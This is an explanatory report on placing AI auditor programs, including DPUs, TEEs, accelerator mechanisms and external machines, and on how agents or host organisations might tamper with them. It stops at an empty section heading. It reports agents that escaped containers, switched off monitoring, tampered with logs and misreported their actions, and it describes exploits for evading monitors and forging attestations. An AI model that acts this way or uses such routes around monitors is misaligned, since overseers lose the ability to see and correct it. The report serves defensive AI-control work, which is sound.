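# Running AI auditors on an organisation's own processors: tamper resistance, hardware control and proof of what is running

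## What it means to run an AI auditor on an organisation's own processors

Companies increasingly use monitoring programs to watch their AI agents, which are AI models that can execute code, open files and use a network on someone's behalf. An agent produces more activity than people can read, so the monitor, often itself an AI model, reads what the agent does and raises an alarm or blocks the action. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes them as the main oversight of agents working inside the companies.

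The monitoring program can run on the machine that runs the agent, in a shielded region of that machine's chip, on a second processor in the same server, on the AI chip itself, or on a computer that belongs to someone else. In every case but the last, the organisation whose AI is being examined owns or rents the hardware, so the agent or the organisation might tamper with the program.

This report uses four terms to distinguish the parties. The *watched system* is the AI model or agent being observed. The *auditor program* is the software that observes it and reports or acts on what it finds. The *host organisation* owns or operates the watched system and runs the auditor program on its own processors. The *audit body* is the people or institution, usually outside the host organisation, who are responsible for the auditor program's verdicts.

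People often call both the auditor program and the audit body "the auditor". The phrase "people or systems overseeing an AI system", from the *Technical primer* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), fits either. In the summer of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a break-in by agents at OpenAI into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so METR's small team gave much of the reading to AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost at roughly $400,000 and report that METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for a higher usage limit, which rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR was the audit body, the models that read the transcripts were the auditor program,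 and OpenAI was the host organisation, which controlled how fast the models could read. The distinction between body and program matters because someone could trust METR's staff completely and still doubt that the models had reported accurately, as METR itself did at the end.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes the same distinction in a setting far from AI safety. A language model scores grant applications, a public agency operates the model, and a separate appeal board has the right to check that the declared model produced the scores.

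Where to run the auditor program became a practical question in 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). The Hugging Face breach prompted a wave of similar admissions (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for containing agents in response to these incidents, reports that follow-up audits found some agents had switched off monitoring and tampered with logs.

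### Processors, privilege and protected regions

A server for AI work contains several kinds of processor. The central processing unit (CPU) runs programs of any kind, including the operating system and the tools an agent calls. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the most familiar kind of AI accelerator, apply the same few operations to many pieces of data at once, which suits the arithmetic inside a neural network. Both keep most of their working data on separate memory chips.

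Many servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a processor on the network card with its own cores and software. According to the chip designer NVIDIA, cloud providers already run their control software on DPUs. NVIDIA's 2026 server design gives the DPU control of all network traffic into and out of the machine, and the operating system on the CPU cannot see or change the DPU's network settings. A customer who rents the whole machine and has full rights on its CPU therefore cannot control the DPU.

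Software on the CPU runs in layers, and the lower layers have power over the higher ones. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, walks through the start-up sequence:

1. Boot code in the chip's read-only memory runs first, unconditionally, and loads the next stage.
2. Firmware prepares the memory and the attached devices. It then starts a bootloader, and can refuse to do so without a valid signature.
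3. The bootloader finds the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it.
4. On shared machines a hypervisor divides the hardware into virtual machines (VMs), each with an operating system of its own. The hypervisor normally manages the memory of every VM and can therefore read it.
5. Applications start last and have the fewest rights.

Start-up order and privilege do not match exactly, because a hypervisor has more privilege than the operating systems inside its VMs. On Arm processors, applications run at privilege level 0, a VM's kernel at level 1, the hypervisor at level 2, and a small piece of firmware called the Monitor at level 3, the most privileged.

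An auditor program that runs as an ordinary application depends on all the software and hardware beneath it. An agent that takes over the kernel, or an administrator who already has that access, can halt the auditor, feed it false data or edit its log.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an exception to this order. It is a region of the processor whose memory and code are closed to the rest of the machine, including the operating system and hypervisor. Phones have had TEEs for years. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites Apple's Secure Enclave and phones that use TEEs to check fingerprints or faces and to guard cryptographic keys. Some TEEs physically block access to part of the memory. Others encrypt data on its way from the processor to the memory chips, with a key that no software can read, so the hypervisor can still move the data around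 but cannot read it.

Early versions such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, which programmers had to write specifically for SGX. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect an entire virtual machine, called a *confidential VM*, which can run existing programs largely unchanged. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a comparable mode and can encrypt its link to the CPU, which matters because large models do not run on a CPU alone. The hardware also records a fingerprint of the software it loaded. In a procedure called attestation, it signs this fingerprint so that a remote party can check it.

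A TEE does little more than keep others out of a program's memory. If the program sends its data to another server, the data leaves the protected region, as Gloria Z points out, without anyone having to break encryption. The hypervisor also decides when the program gets processor time, so a host organisation that cannot read or alter an auditor program in a TEE can still deny it that time or switch it off.

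### Where the auditor program can run

The placements differ in what the auditor program shares with the watched system and in who physically holds the hardware. A machine outside the organisation is the baseline for comparing the other four placements.

| Placement | What it shares with the watched system | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Same software stack | CPU, memory, network card, and usually a kernel or hypervisor | Host organisation, or the cloud provider it rents from |
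| TEE on the same chip | CPU, memory chips and the hypervisor's scheduling; the contents of its memory stay separate if it has a TEE to itself | Host organisation or cloud provider; the chip maker supplies the TEE and its keys |
| Separate processor in the same server (DPU) | The server, its power supply and its network connection, but no CPU, memory or operating system | Host organisation or cloud provider, which also chooses the DPU's software |
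| Mechanism built into the accelerator, or sealed in beside it | The accelerator itself, or its casing and data connections | Host organisation owns the chip; its designer usually has to build or support the mechanism |
| Machine outside the organisation | Only the data that the host organisation passes on | Audit body, or a provider it picks |

Working products exist for the software placement. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a runtime for agents, gives each agent a supervisor that runs outside the agent's own process. The supervisor checks outgoing requests against a policy and holds the real passwords and access keys, which it inserts only into requests that pass. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which stops a research job by cutting off the model's output to it within 35 seconds of the order. OpenAI put the stop in the software that runs the models rather than in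 the researchers' own code, because that code is scattered across many projects and changes constantly. Both arrangements separate the overseer from the agent to some degree, but a supervisor that shares the agent's machine is only as secure as the software isolation between them. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped from containers, a light form of software isolation, and from full virtual machines.

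Auditors placed at the accelerator exist mainly as proposals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that monitors how an accelerator is working and checks this against agreed rules. A casing around the processor would show or respond to physical tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would put this processor between the AI chip and the rest of the world, with access to everything that passes in either direction. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes only a circuit block inside the chip that allows or forbids the chip's use, and leaves control over particular models or workloads to future work.

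Time is the main obstacle. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding such hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts serious work. A processor fitted beside an existing chip, perhaps in place of its network controller, could be ready sooner, but an attacker could disconnect it more easily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favours the add-on in the near term, on the grounds that one secure processor that rival parties both trust is much easier to design than a new generation of AI chips to the same standard.

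Running the auditor program on a machine outside the organisation avoids nearly all of this. The watched system has no shared memory or kernel to attack, and the host organisation has no administrator's login. But the auditor program then receives only what the host organisation sends.

### Two threats

Two different parties may want to interfere with an auditor program, and they have different means.

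A monitored AI system has whatever access its tools give it, plus any it gains by breaking in. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The newspaper does not report that any agent used either flaw. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

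The host organisation controls the administrator's password, the building and the power switch. Bicakci's list of what could go wrong inside a grant agency applies here almost unchanged. An operator can run a different version of the program from the one it declared, filter the material before it reaches the program, or rewrite the verdict afterwards. A host organisation can also influence the audit body instead of tampering with the program, for instance by deciding in advance which employees its outside evaluators may talk to freely, as OpenAI did, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

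An auditor's placement can protect it from the system it watches without protecting it from the organisation that hosts it. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes Sentry, a watchdog that runs on a DPU. An auditor placed there should keep working even if an agent breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the server's operating system, because the DPU is a separate processor with its own operating system. But the operator writes the rules that Sentry applies, as Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* observes, so an administrator who wants one agent left alone can change a rule.

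Software-only designs often set aside the second threat from the start. *Kairos* (2026), which holds back an agent's actions until a monitor releases them, assumes that the agent may be fully hostile but that the host machine and the monitor are trustworthy. That is sensible for a company guarding against its own agents, but an outsider who doubts the company can't take the machine and the monitor on trust.

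Abdollahi and colleagues motivate their design, Airlock, with the reverse case. If an agent and its supervisor run in the same confidential VM, the host organisation's software can't reach either of them. But they share an operating system, and if the agent seizes it, the agent controls both. Airlock therefore gives each its own confidential VM. The agent's VM can exchange data with the outside through only two channels, one for network traffic and one for files. Both pass through the supervisor's VM, which checks and logs the data. Firmware below both VMs prevents the agent from opening a third channel, even if it controls its own kernel.

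In principle, this arrangement addresses both threats, even if the agent and host work together, but only if the chip, its firmware and the supervisor's own code are all sound. The design does not protect against physical attacks, although a host organisation has physical access to its servers. Airlock is also a prototype. No commercial processor with the Arm features it needs was available, so the researchers tested it on an emulator and on a development board that imitates those features in software.

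Even a perfect version would protect only the auditor program that is running. Gloria Z points out that a machine's operator can start a second VM next to the audited one and run a different model in it without monitoring. Neither VM can detect the other, because the isolation that protects the auditor program also hides the VM beside it.

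## What the auditor gains and loses by being close to the system it watches

An auditor program has to observe the watched system, stay out of its reach and stop it when necessary, and no placement is best for all three. *Visibility* is how much of the system's activity the auditor can read and interpret correctly. *Isolation* is how hard it would be for the system to alter or halt the auditor. The *power to intervene* is what the auditor can stop, and how soon.

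At one extreme, a debugger attached to an agent's process can read all of its memory and freeze it between two instructions, but the debugger depends on an operating system that the agent might take over. At the other, a program in another building that receives copies of the agent's network traffic is much harder to attack, but it can't see what the agent does inside its own machine. Each copy also arrives after the original has been sent, so the program can raise an alarm but can't block the traffic.

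### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers worked on this conflict long before AI agents existed. In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed that some users would write hostile programs. He proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program's memory against a list of what that program may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. It also had to be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody could know that it worked.

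A monitor that checks every attempt to access a resource must sit between each program and everything the program might use. Designers therefore put it in the kernel, which already handles those requests. Kernels then grew to millions of lines of code, far too many to analyse completely, and a flaw anywhere in the kernel could expose the monitor.

An AI auditor also has a harder decision to make than Anderson's monitor, which can use a short piece of code to look up whether a program may open a certain file. The auditor must judge whether a series of permitted actions adds up to sabotage, and developers use language models for this because the question has no definite answer to look up. But nobody can analyse and test a large language model completely, so an auditor built on one fails Anderson's size requirement wherever it runs.

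One remedy is to let the model judge first and have a simpler program with fixed rules make the final decision. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an experiment in which NVIDIA tried this with OpenShell. AI agents tried to obtain write access to a protected code repository over ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions, and its one reported error was to approve a malformed proposal that contained write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. NVIDIA ran the test itself, and nine hours of attempts on one target is a small trial.

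### Watching from outside the operating system

By the early 2000s, companies used two kinds of intrusion detector. One ran on the computer it protected and could monitor it in detail, but an intruder who took over the computer could disable the detector. The other monitored the network, where intruders could hardly reach it, but could detect little of what happened inside each machine.

Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum (2003) proposed a compromise in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. They ran the protected system in a virtual machine (VM) and put the detector outside it. The hypervisor isolates the detector from the VM's software. It also has access to the VM's entire state, including the registers that hold the values a processor is currently using, and can pause the VM when a particular event occurs, such as an attempt to change a protected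 area of memory.

Their prototype, Livewire, included a "lie detector". It got a list of running programs from the operating system inside the VM, built a second list from the VM's raw memory, and raised an alarm if the two differed. A program missing from the operating system's list was probably being hidden. A detector inside the VM would struggle to make this comparison, because it would depend on the same operating system for both lists.

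Livewire still shared a processor with the system it watched, and a flaw in a hypervisor can let software escape its VM.

Nick Petroni and colleagues (2004) avoided sharing a processor with the server by running their monitor, Copilot, on an add-in card with its own processor and memory. The card read the server's main memory directly over the device bus, a method called direct memory access (DMA). It hashed the parts of the kernel that should never change, compared the hashes with known good values, and sent the results to a separate computer over its own link. Copilot detected 12 real rootkits (programs that alter an operating system to hide an intruder), each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the server by less than 1%. Because it didn't rely on the server's software, it could keep working after an intruder had taken over the kernel.

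Copilot could observe less than Livewire. It could not read the processor's registers, and it read memory at intervals, so it had no record of what happened between readings. Livewire could pause the machine it watched, while the Copilot prototype reported to an administrator, who was left to respond. Moving the monitor to a separate card had improved isolation but reduced visibility and removed most of the power to intervene.

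### The semantic gap

An auditor outside the operating system reads unlabelled bytes. To list the programs running on a Linux machine, it needs the location of the first entry in the kernel's process list, and the positions within each entry of the program's name and the address of the next entry. It must also convert the kernel's addresses into physical locations in the memory chips. These details change from one kernel version to the next. Peter Chen and Brian Noble (2001) called this problem the *semantic gap* in *When Virtual Is Better Than Real*.

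DOCA Argus, the memory-reading part of NVIDIA's agent platform, shows how much work this takes. It runs on a BlueField DPU and uses DMA, as Copilot did. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus tries to find each system's configuration automatically. If that fails, an administrator downloads the debugging symbols for the server's exact kernel, generates a map of its data structures, copies the map to the DPU, and repeats the process after every kernel update. Argus can then report which programs started or stopped, which files and network connections they opened, and whether a program matches a list of approved hashes. It also has an alert for hidden processes, which Livewire's lie detector also looked for.

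An auditor that knows how a kernel normally lays out its data can still misread memory if the kernel has stopped following that layout. *SoK: Introspections on Trust and the Semantic Gap* (Jain et al., 2014) treats decoding an uncompromised kernel's memory as a largely solved engineering problem, and decoding the memory of a kernel under an attacker's control as an open one. It found that most tools rely on the kernel keeping its data where it should. An auditor that reads memory through a card on the bus may not even get the same bytes as the processor. In 2007 Joanna Rutkowska demonstrated that software on some AMD machines could make the two read different contents at the same address.

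Memory is a better source than a report from software that may be compromised, but Argus's interpretation of it depends on the map, the kernel's behaviour and the path by which the bytes arrive. NVIDIA's description of memory as the "authoritative source of truth" for system activity is therefore too strong.

Network traffic has to go through similar steps. A network card handles packets, most of them encrypted. An auditor program must decrypt them, assemble them into messages, and work out which parts are instructions to a model, which are its replies and which are requests to use a tool.

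AI agents add a difficulty that did not arise with Livewire or Copilot. A rootkit changes things that should never change, so comparing hashes can reveal it. Similarly, NVIDIA says that containers started from the same image should behave consistently and predictably, and that Argus looks for deviations such as an unfamiliar program or the use of a command shell. But a coding agent writes new programs and uses a command shell as part of its ordinary work, so an operator who applies these alerts to it unchanged should expect many false alarms. Even a perfectly decoded list of the programs an agent ran would not show whether it ran them to do its assigned task.

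### NVIDIA's platform as a test case

NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. NVIDIA (2026) cited recent escapes of AI agents from test environments as the reason, and noted that some of these agents had misreported what they did. In October it followed with the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which uses the same main parts in a larger system.

The design runs an agent's model on NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. The agent's *harness*, the program that sends prompts to the model and carries out the tool calls in its replies, runs on a Vera CPU inside an OpenShell sandbox. Sentry, the watchdog, runs on a BlueField-4 DPU in the same server as the CPU. All traffic between that server and the model must pass through the DPU.

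The agent's traffic therefore crosses the DPU at least twice per turn, once when the harness sends a prompt and once when the model replies. If the reply calls for a tool, the harness runs it inside the sandbox, where the kernel limits which files and processes the agent can use. An OpenShell supervisor, as Infosecurity Magazine describes, checks any outgoing request before it goes through the DPU.

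| Part | Where it runs | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Vera CPU, the agent's own machine | Outgoing requests, and file and process activity in the sandbox | Refuse a request, restrict files and processes, withhold passwords and keys |
| DOCA Tower | BlueField-4 DPU | Traffic between the agent and its model, tools and outside services | Refuse or cut off traffic |
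| DOCA Argus | BlueField-4 DPU | Kernel data structures in the server's memory | Report events and alerts, which other parts can act on |

DOCA Tower is a proxy, a program that receives traffic and passes it on. In a technical post on Sentry, NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a layer that inspects traffic in both directions between an agent and the outside. According to an AI-generated summary on the same page, Tower ends the encrypted connection, reads the request, and checks it against rules written for Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine. A proxy can normally read encrypted requests only if the program on the other end accepts its certificate, so the operator has to set that up on the watched machine.

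Sentry addresses part of the semantic gap by combining Tower and Argus. Tower has the text of a request but no information about what else the sending program is doing. Argus has the list of running programs but, by design, reads only kernel structures, so it has no access to prompts. The summary gives the example of rules that depend on whether the agent's container and software match approved versions. A related program, DOCA Vault, does something similar for stored files. NVIDIA says the DPU presents network storage to the server as a local drive, so Vault can check each attempt to open, read or write a file and use information from Argus about the process behind it.

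Sentry also keeps tamper-evident records on the DPU, where an agent that has taken over the server's operating system should be unable to edit them. The summary describes the DPU's reports as attested. These records are more trustworthy than an agent's own account of its work, since some escaped agents misreported what they did. They cover only what Tower and Argus observed, which may be less than what the agent did.

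#### How fast it acts, and who has checked

NVIDIA claims that if an agent tries to leave its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds" (IT-Online, *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*, 2026). The announcement gives no test conditions, and it is unclear whether the time is measured from the agent's attempt or from when Sentry detects it.

A DPU can drop a packet almost instantly once a rule has matched. Argus pauses between memory scans for milliseconds, seconds or minutes, as the operator chooses, so it may not detect a change until the next scan. Sentry can also use AI models to classify an agent's communications, but a language model of any size usually takes more than a few milliseconds to classify a message. A response within milliseconds is therefore plausible for a simple rule on traffic but doubtful for a judgement about what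 an agent is trying to do. Other stop mechanisms are much slower. OpenAI's Control Room takes up to 35 seconds from the order. NVIDIA says that an integration by the software company ServiceNow revokes an agent's access "within seconds" (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, 2026).

No independent test of Sentry's speed or accuracy appears to have been published by late October 2026. NVIDIA conducted the experiment with 416 decisions, which concerned OpenShell rather than Sentry. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted activity, since that depends on how the operator configures the rules and whether the monitor recognises harmful behaviour. NVIDIA's claim that Sentry lets a system run up to 20% more agents also lacks outside confirmation. A gain is plausible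 in principle, because work moved to the DPU no longer takes up the CPU.

Sentry is still a reference design, a blueprint that customers and hardware makers can build from. Biometric Update calls it optional, and Help Net Security notes that it requires supported hardware. NVIDIA said in October that the wider reference architecture was "available now". An organisation could use some of the parts today without the rest of Sentry. OpenShell is open-source software, and NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus* (2025) has been available for download since September 2025, with version 1.5.0 following in September 2026.

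### Does separate hardware make an auditor tamper-resistant?

NVIDIA argues that because security functions on the DPU are isolated from the system they protect, attackers can neither tamper with them nor bypass them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The watched system cannot exceed its privileges.
2. The auditor program sits beyond those privileges.
3. Nothing that the two share offers a way across.
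4. Everything relevant passes the auditor program.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows. Each of them needs some qualification.

The claim that the watched system cannot exceed its privileges is false if taken literally, as shown by the escapes that prompted NVIDIA to build the platform. The argument can still hold if "privileges" means everything that software on the main CPU could ever obtain. An agent that takes over the kernel then fully controls the main CPU but has no control over the auditor's processor, which is why Copilot was put on a card.

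Stolen or inherited authority is harder to deal with. An agent that obtains a DPU administrator's login doesn't need to break out of anything, so separate hardware helps only if its credentials are separate too. Such access is a realistic worry at companies whose agents work on company infrastructure. METR and Redwood Research found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with their users' full permissions, and some users at any such company administer servers.

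The auditor program's code is largely beyond the reach of those privileges, because a BlueField DPU has its own cores, memory and operating system. The separation also depends partly on configuration. NVIDIA's hardware manuals distinguish the standard "DPU mode" from a stricter "zero-trust mode", which prevents a server administrator from reaching the DPU through the server. The Argus guide specifies DPU mode, so an operator who wants full separation has to choose zero-trust mode instead.

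The auditor program's inputs are less well protected than its code. A server's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of memory attached devices can reach. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *DOCA Argus Service*, tells operators who want to watch virtual machines to put this unit into "passthrough" mode through a kernel setting on the monitored server. On servers without virtual machines, operators can do the same or turn the unit off. Passthrough mode also relaxes the limits on the server's other devices, so the operator gives up some protection against a faulty or hostile card to let the auditor see memory.

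Some monitoring tools also depend on data generated on the server they watch. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes Argus as needing no configuration on the server, but the set-up steps include generating the memory map there and, on some machines, changing kernel settings and restarting. An older NVIDIA tool, the App Shield agent, compares a program's memory with a baseline. NVIDIA tells the operator to generate this baseline on the server when the program starts, so it is of little use if the server is already compromised.

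An agent or administrator that controls the server's kernel can partly influence what Argus can read, but none of this lets an agent rewrite Argus. A complete loss of visibility would at least leave traces, because Argus logs an error when it cannot identify the operating system or start watching it. These errors are useful only if an operator treats them as possible tampering.

The auditor is protected only if nothing it shares with the watched system gives an attacker a way across. The DPU and the CPU share a chassis, a power supply and a bus. They also share data, because the auditor has to read what the watched system writes. Argus decodes memory from a kernel that may be compromised, and Tower decodes messages that an agent composed. Software that decodes hostile data sometimes has flaws that let the data take control of it. If an AI model reads the data, the text may also lead it to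 the wrong verdict. Greater visibility increases these risks, because each new kind of data requires more code to interpret it.

Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to rule such flaws out. The DPU's software is far larger than that. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* lists Ubuntu 24.04, a general-purpose version of Linux, as BlueField's default operating system. Tower builds on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy, and Sentry can run AI classifiers as well. Even so, an attacker who has taken over the server must find a flaw in a separate system that they can reach only through a narrow interface, which is much harder than switching off a program on the same machine. But nobody has verified that an attacker can't get through. Hardwareluxx points out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that watches them, so both could share a mistake. People who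 can open the server, or who hold the vendor's signing keys, can attack the DPU in other ways.

Tower comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that the machine invoke the monitor every time, because a prompt or reply must pass through it to reach the other side. Argus is more like Copilot. It samples memory at intervals, and the server's programs can act without waiting for it.

How much traffic Tower can monitor depends on the data centre's layout. According to WWT, a technology integrator, two kinds of traffic bypass the DPU. GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, a direct connection between them. Where operators use a network called InfiniBand to train models across racks, that traffic goes through other network cards, although Argus still gathers metadata about it. Ethernet traffic between racks does pass through a BlueField-4. So Tower is well placed to monitor an agent's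 exchanges with its model or the internet, but not to follow a training run. But if an agent and its model run on the same machine, their exchanges may never reach the network card.

Tower also cannot read the activations inside a model, which stay on the GPUs, although it can read the text that the model returns. Researchers use activations to try to infer information that the text does not contain. An auditor program that needs them has to run on the GPUs or receive a copy from software that does.

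The argument gives good reason to believe that an agent would find Sentry's program hard to alter, even with full control of the server. It gives weaker reason to believe that Sentry's evidence is complete or correct. It hardly applies to the operator, who legitimately controls the DPU.

#### What the short distance adds

The protection comes from isolation, and the short distance between the two processors adds nothing to it. A separate computer in the next rack, on the same network path and with no login from the watched server, would be at least as hard for an agent to tamper with, and it would not share a bus with the server.

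Being inside the server mainly gives the DPU better visibility. It can read the server's memory without help from any program there, whereas a computer elsewhere would need a device or program in the server to do the same. The DPU can also act somewhat faster, though the advantage is smaller than the marketing implies. A message usually crosses a data centre in well under a millisecond, so an inline machine in the same building could also cut off an agent within milliseconds. The delay becomes serious for a machine in another city or country, and more so for one that receives only periodic logs.

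Argus gets this extra visibility by reading memory, which also creates its most troublesome dependencies on the server, because it needs the IOMMU setting and the map of the kernel. An auditor program that inspected only traffic would need neither, but it would observe less.

### Does encrypting an agent's memory blind the auditor?

An organisation might run an agent in a confidential VM to protect customers' data or the agent's own code. The encryption that stops the hypervisor from reading the VM's memory would normally also stop a DPU from reading it from outside. The processor either blocks a device's attempt to read the VM's private memory or returns encrypted bytes, which a map of the kernel can't help interpret. Argus could still observe the server's own operating system and detect that a VM was running, but it couldn't identify the programs inside.

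NVIDIA lists virtual machines among the systems Argus can watch, but does not discuss encrypted VMs in that account. On some machines, VM monitoring and VM encryption conflict before Argus reads anything. Argus needs the IOMMU in passthrough mode to watch VMs. On AMD servers, current Linux kernels do not enable SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential VM technology, in that mode. NVIDIA requires operators of confidential VMs to check before launch that memory encryption and the IOMMU are in the expected state.

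Traffic inspection can still work despite the encryption. A VM has to send its messages out through memory it shares with the outside, and these messages still cross the DPU. Tower can read them if software in the VM accepts Tower's certificate. If it doesn't, Tower can still see the traffic's destination and volume, and can cut the VM off. The DPU would then keep nearly all of its power to intervene but lose most of the information it needs to intervene well.

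One way to recover some visibility is to require the agent's traffic to pass through the auditor program's own confidential VM, as Airlock does, although Airlock's supervisor doesn't read the agent's memory either.

The other option is to admit the DPU to the agent's protected region. Newer processors and devices support a standard called TDISP, which lets a confidential VM check a device's identity and then allow it to read private memory. However, software in the VM decides whether to admit the device, and the auditor program is supposed to watch that same software. An audit body could require the approved version of the software to always admit the auditor, but it would then need a way to confirm that the approved version is the one running.

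## Who controls the hardware

Putting an auditor program on a separate processor does not protect it from an operator who is entitled to log in to both processors. But the operator is rarely the only party with power over a server. The company that designed the chip and whoever runs the building also have some. An audit body that wants to know who controls the hardware has to ask about at least six powers, which often belong to different parties.

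Anyone with physical possession of a server can open the case, attach equipment to the circuit board or carry the machine away. An administrator can log in with full rights, choose the hypervisor and usually choose the firmware that starts the motherboard. Whoever supplies power and network connections can stop an auditor program from running or reporting without touching the server.

The chip's designer usually has two more powers. It signs the chip's firmware, and the chip can refuse to run any firmware without that signature. It also vouches for the identity of each chip that supports attestation, by issuing a certificate that ties the chip's own private signing key to a genuine chip. The designer's certifying key and the chip's key form the *root of trust*, which every later check relies on and nobody can verify from inside the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the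 Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that attestation is more delicate than checking firmware because the chip must keep a private key secret, and anyone who obtains that key can forge the chip's attestations. Checking firmware requires only a public key that nobody can overwrite.

The last power is the right to update the chip or switch it off. Vendors and owners often share this power, because the vendor writes security fixes and the owner decides when to install them.

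| Power | Host organisation rents chips in a cloud | Host organisation owns chips bought from a vendor | Host organisation designs its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Cloud provider | Host organisation, or the data centre where it leases space | Host organisation |
| Administration | Host organisation inside its virtual machines, cloud provider beneath them | Host organisation | Host organisation |
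| Firmware signing | Chip vendor; server maker or cloud provider for the motherboard | Chip vendor; server maker for the motherboard | Host organisation |
| Custody of the root key | Chip vendor, or the cloud provider if it designed the chip | Chip vendor | Host organisation, unless it gives the certifying key to someone else |
| Power and network | Cloud provider | Host organisation or its landlord | Host organisation |
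| Right to update or switch off | Vendor issues updates; cloud provider installs them and can cut off service | Vendor issues updates; host organisation decides whether to install them, and can switch off | Host organisation |

Rented servers are the easiest case for an audit body, because an AI company can't physically tamper with a server in someone else's locked building. The cloud provider could still tamper with it on the company's behalf. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so an audit body shouldn't assume the provider is neutral.

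### When the host organisation designs the chip

Google trains and runs its models on tensor processing units (TPUs), accelerators it designs itself. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (dotmagazine, 2026) lists the "Titan-backed" TPU v5p among the leading hardware roots of trust, along with NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs and Microsoft's Cerberus. Titan is Google's own security chip. Google said in 2017 that each Titan chip receives unique keys during manufacture and that Google certifies those keys through its own offline certification authority. Several people have to act together to use that authority.

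Google was writing about its servers in general, years before the v5p, so we can only infer that TPU attestations work the same way. If they do, an outsider who traces an attestation back to its root will find Google there. Requiring several people to act together is a good defence against one rogue employee, but it doesn't help an audit body that doubts the company itself.

The same chip can be less of a problem when the audit concerns a company other than its maker. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, so an audit body that examined Anthropic's models on them would rely on a root key that Anthropic doesn't hold.

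Apple is in much the same position as Google, but has involved an outsider. It designs the main chips in the servers for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and certifies the chips' keys. It said in 2024 that it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, checks the machine again when it reaches the data centre, and has an observer from outside the company monitor the process. It certifies the server's keys only after these checks. The observer makes it harder to add a tampered server unnoticed, but depends on Apple for access and can't see what the circuits inside a finished chip do.

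Besides having a witness, an audit body could ask to hold the certifying key itself, or require that each chip's certificate carry its signature as well as the designer's. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over several parties and keys in this way. This would be a real concession for a company that designs its own chips, because it would no longer control one of the items in the table.

### Can an owner always defeat an auditor it houses?

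There is an old view in computer security that anyone with physical possession of a machine will eventually control it. An auditor program relies on the chip beneath it to keep its secrets and compute correctly, but the host organisation keeps that chip in its own building and can work on it in private for as long as it likes. On this view, a host with enough time, money and skill can extract the chip's secrets or corrupt the memory the chip uses. With the signing key, it can also produce attestations that a distant audit body can't distinguish from genuine ones. The host can therefore interfere with the auditor program without anyone outside noticing.

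The owner of a server can stop an auditing program by unplugging the machine, but deceiving the audit body is harder. An audit body that expects a signed report every minute will soon notice that the reports have stopped, so the owner gains little unless it can pass the gap off as a fault.

Whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on how hard it is for someone who physically has the chip to extract its secrets. Recent research suggests this is much easier than chip buyers might have hoped.

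#### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 established

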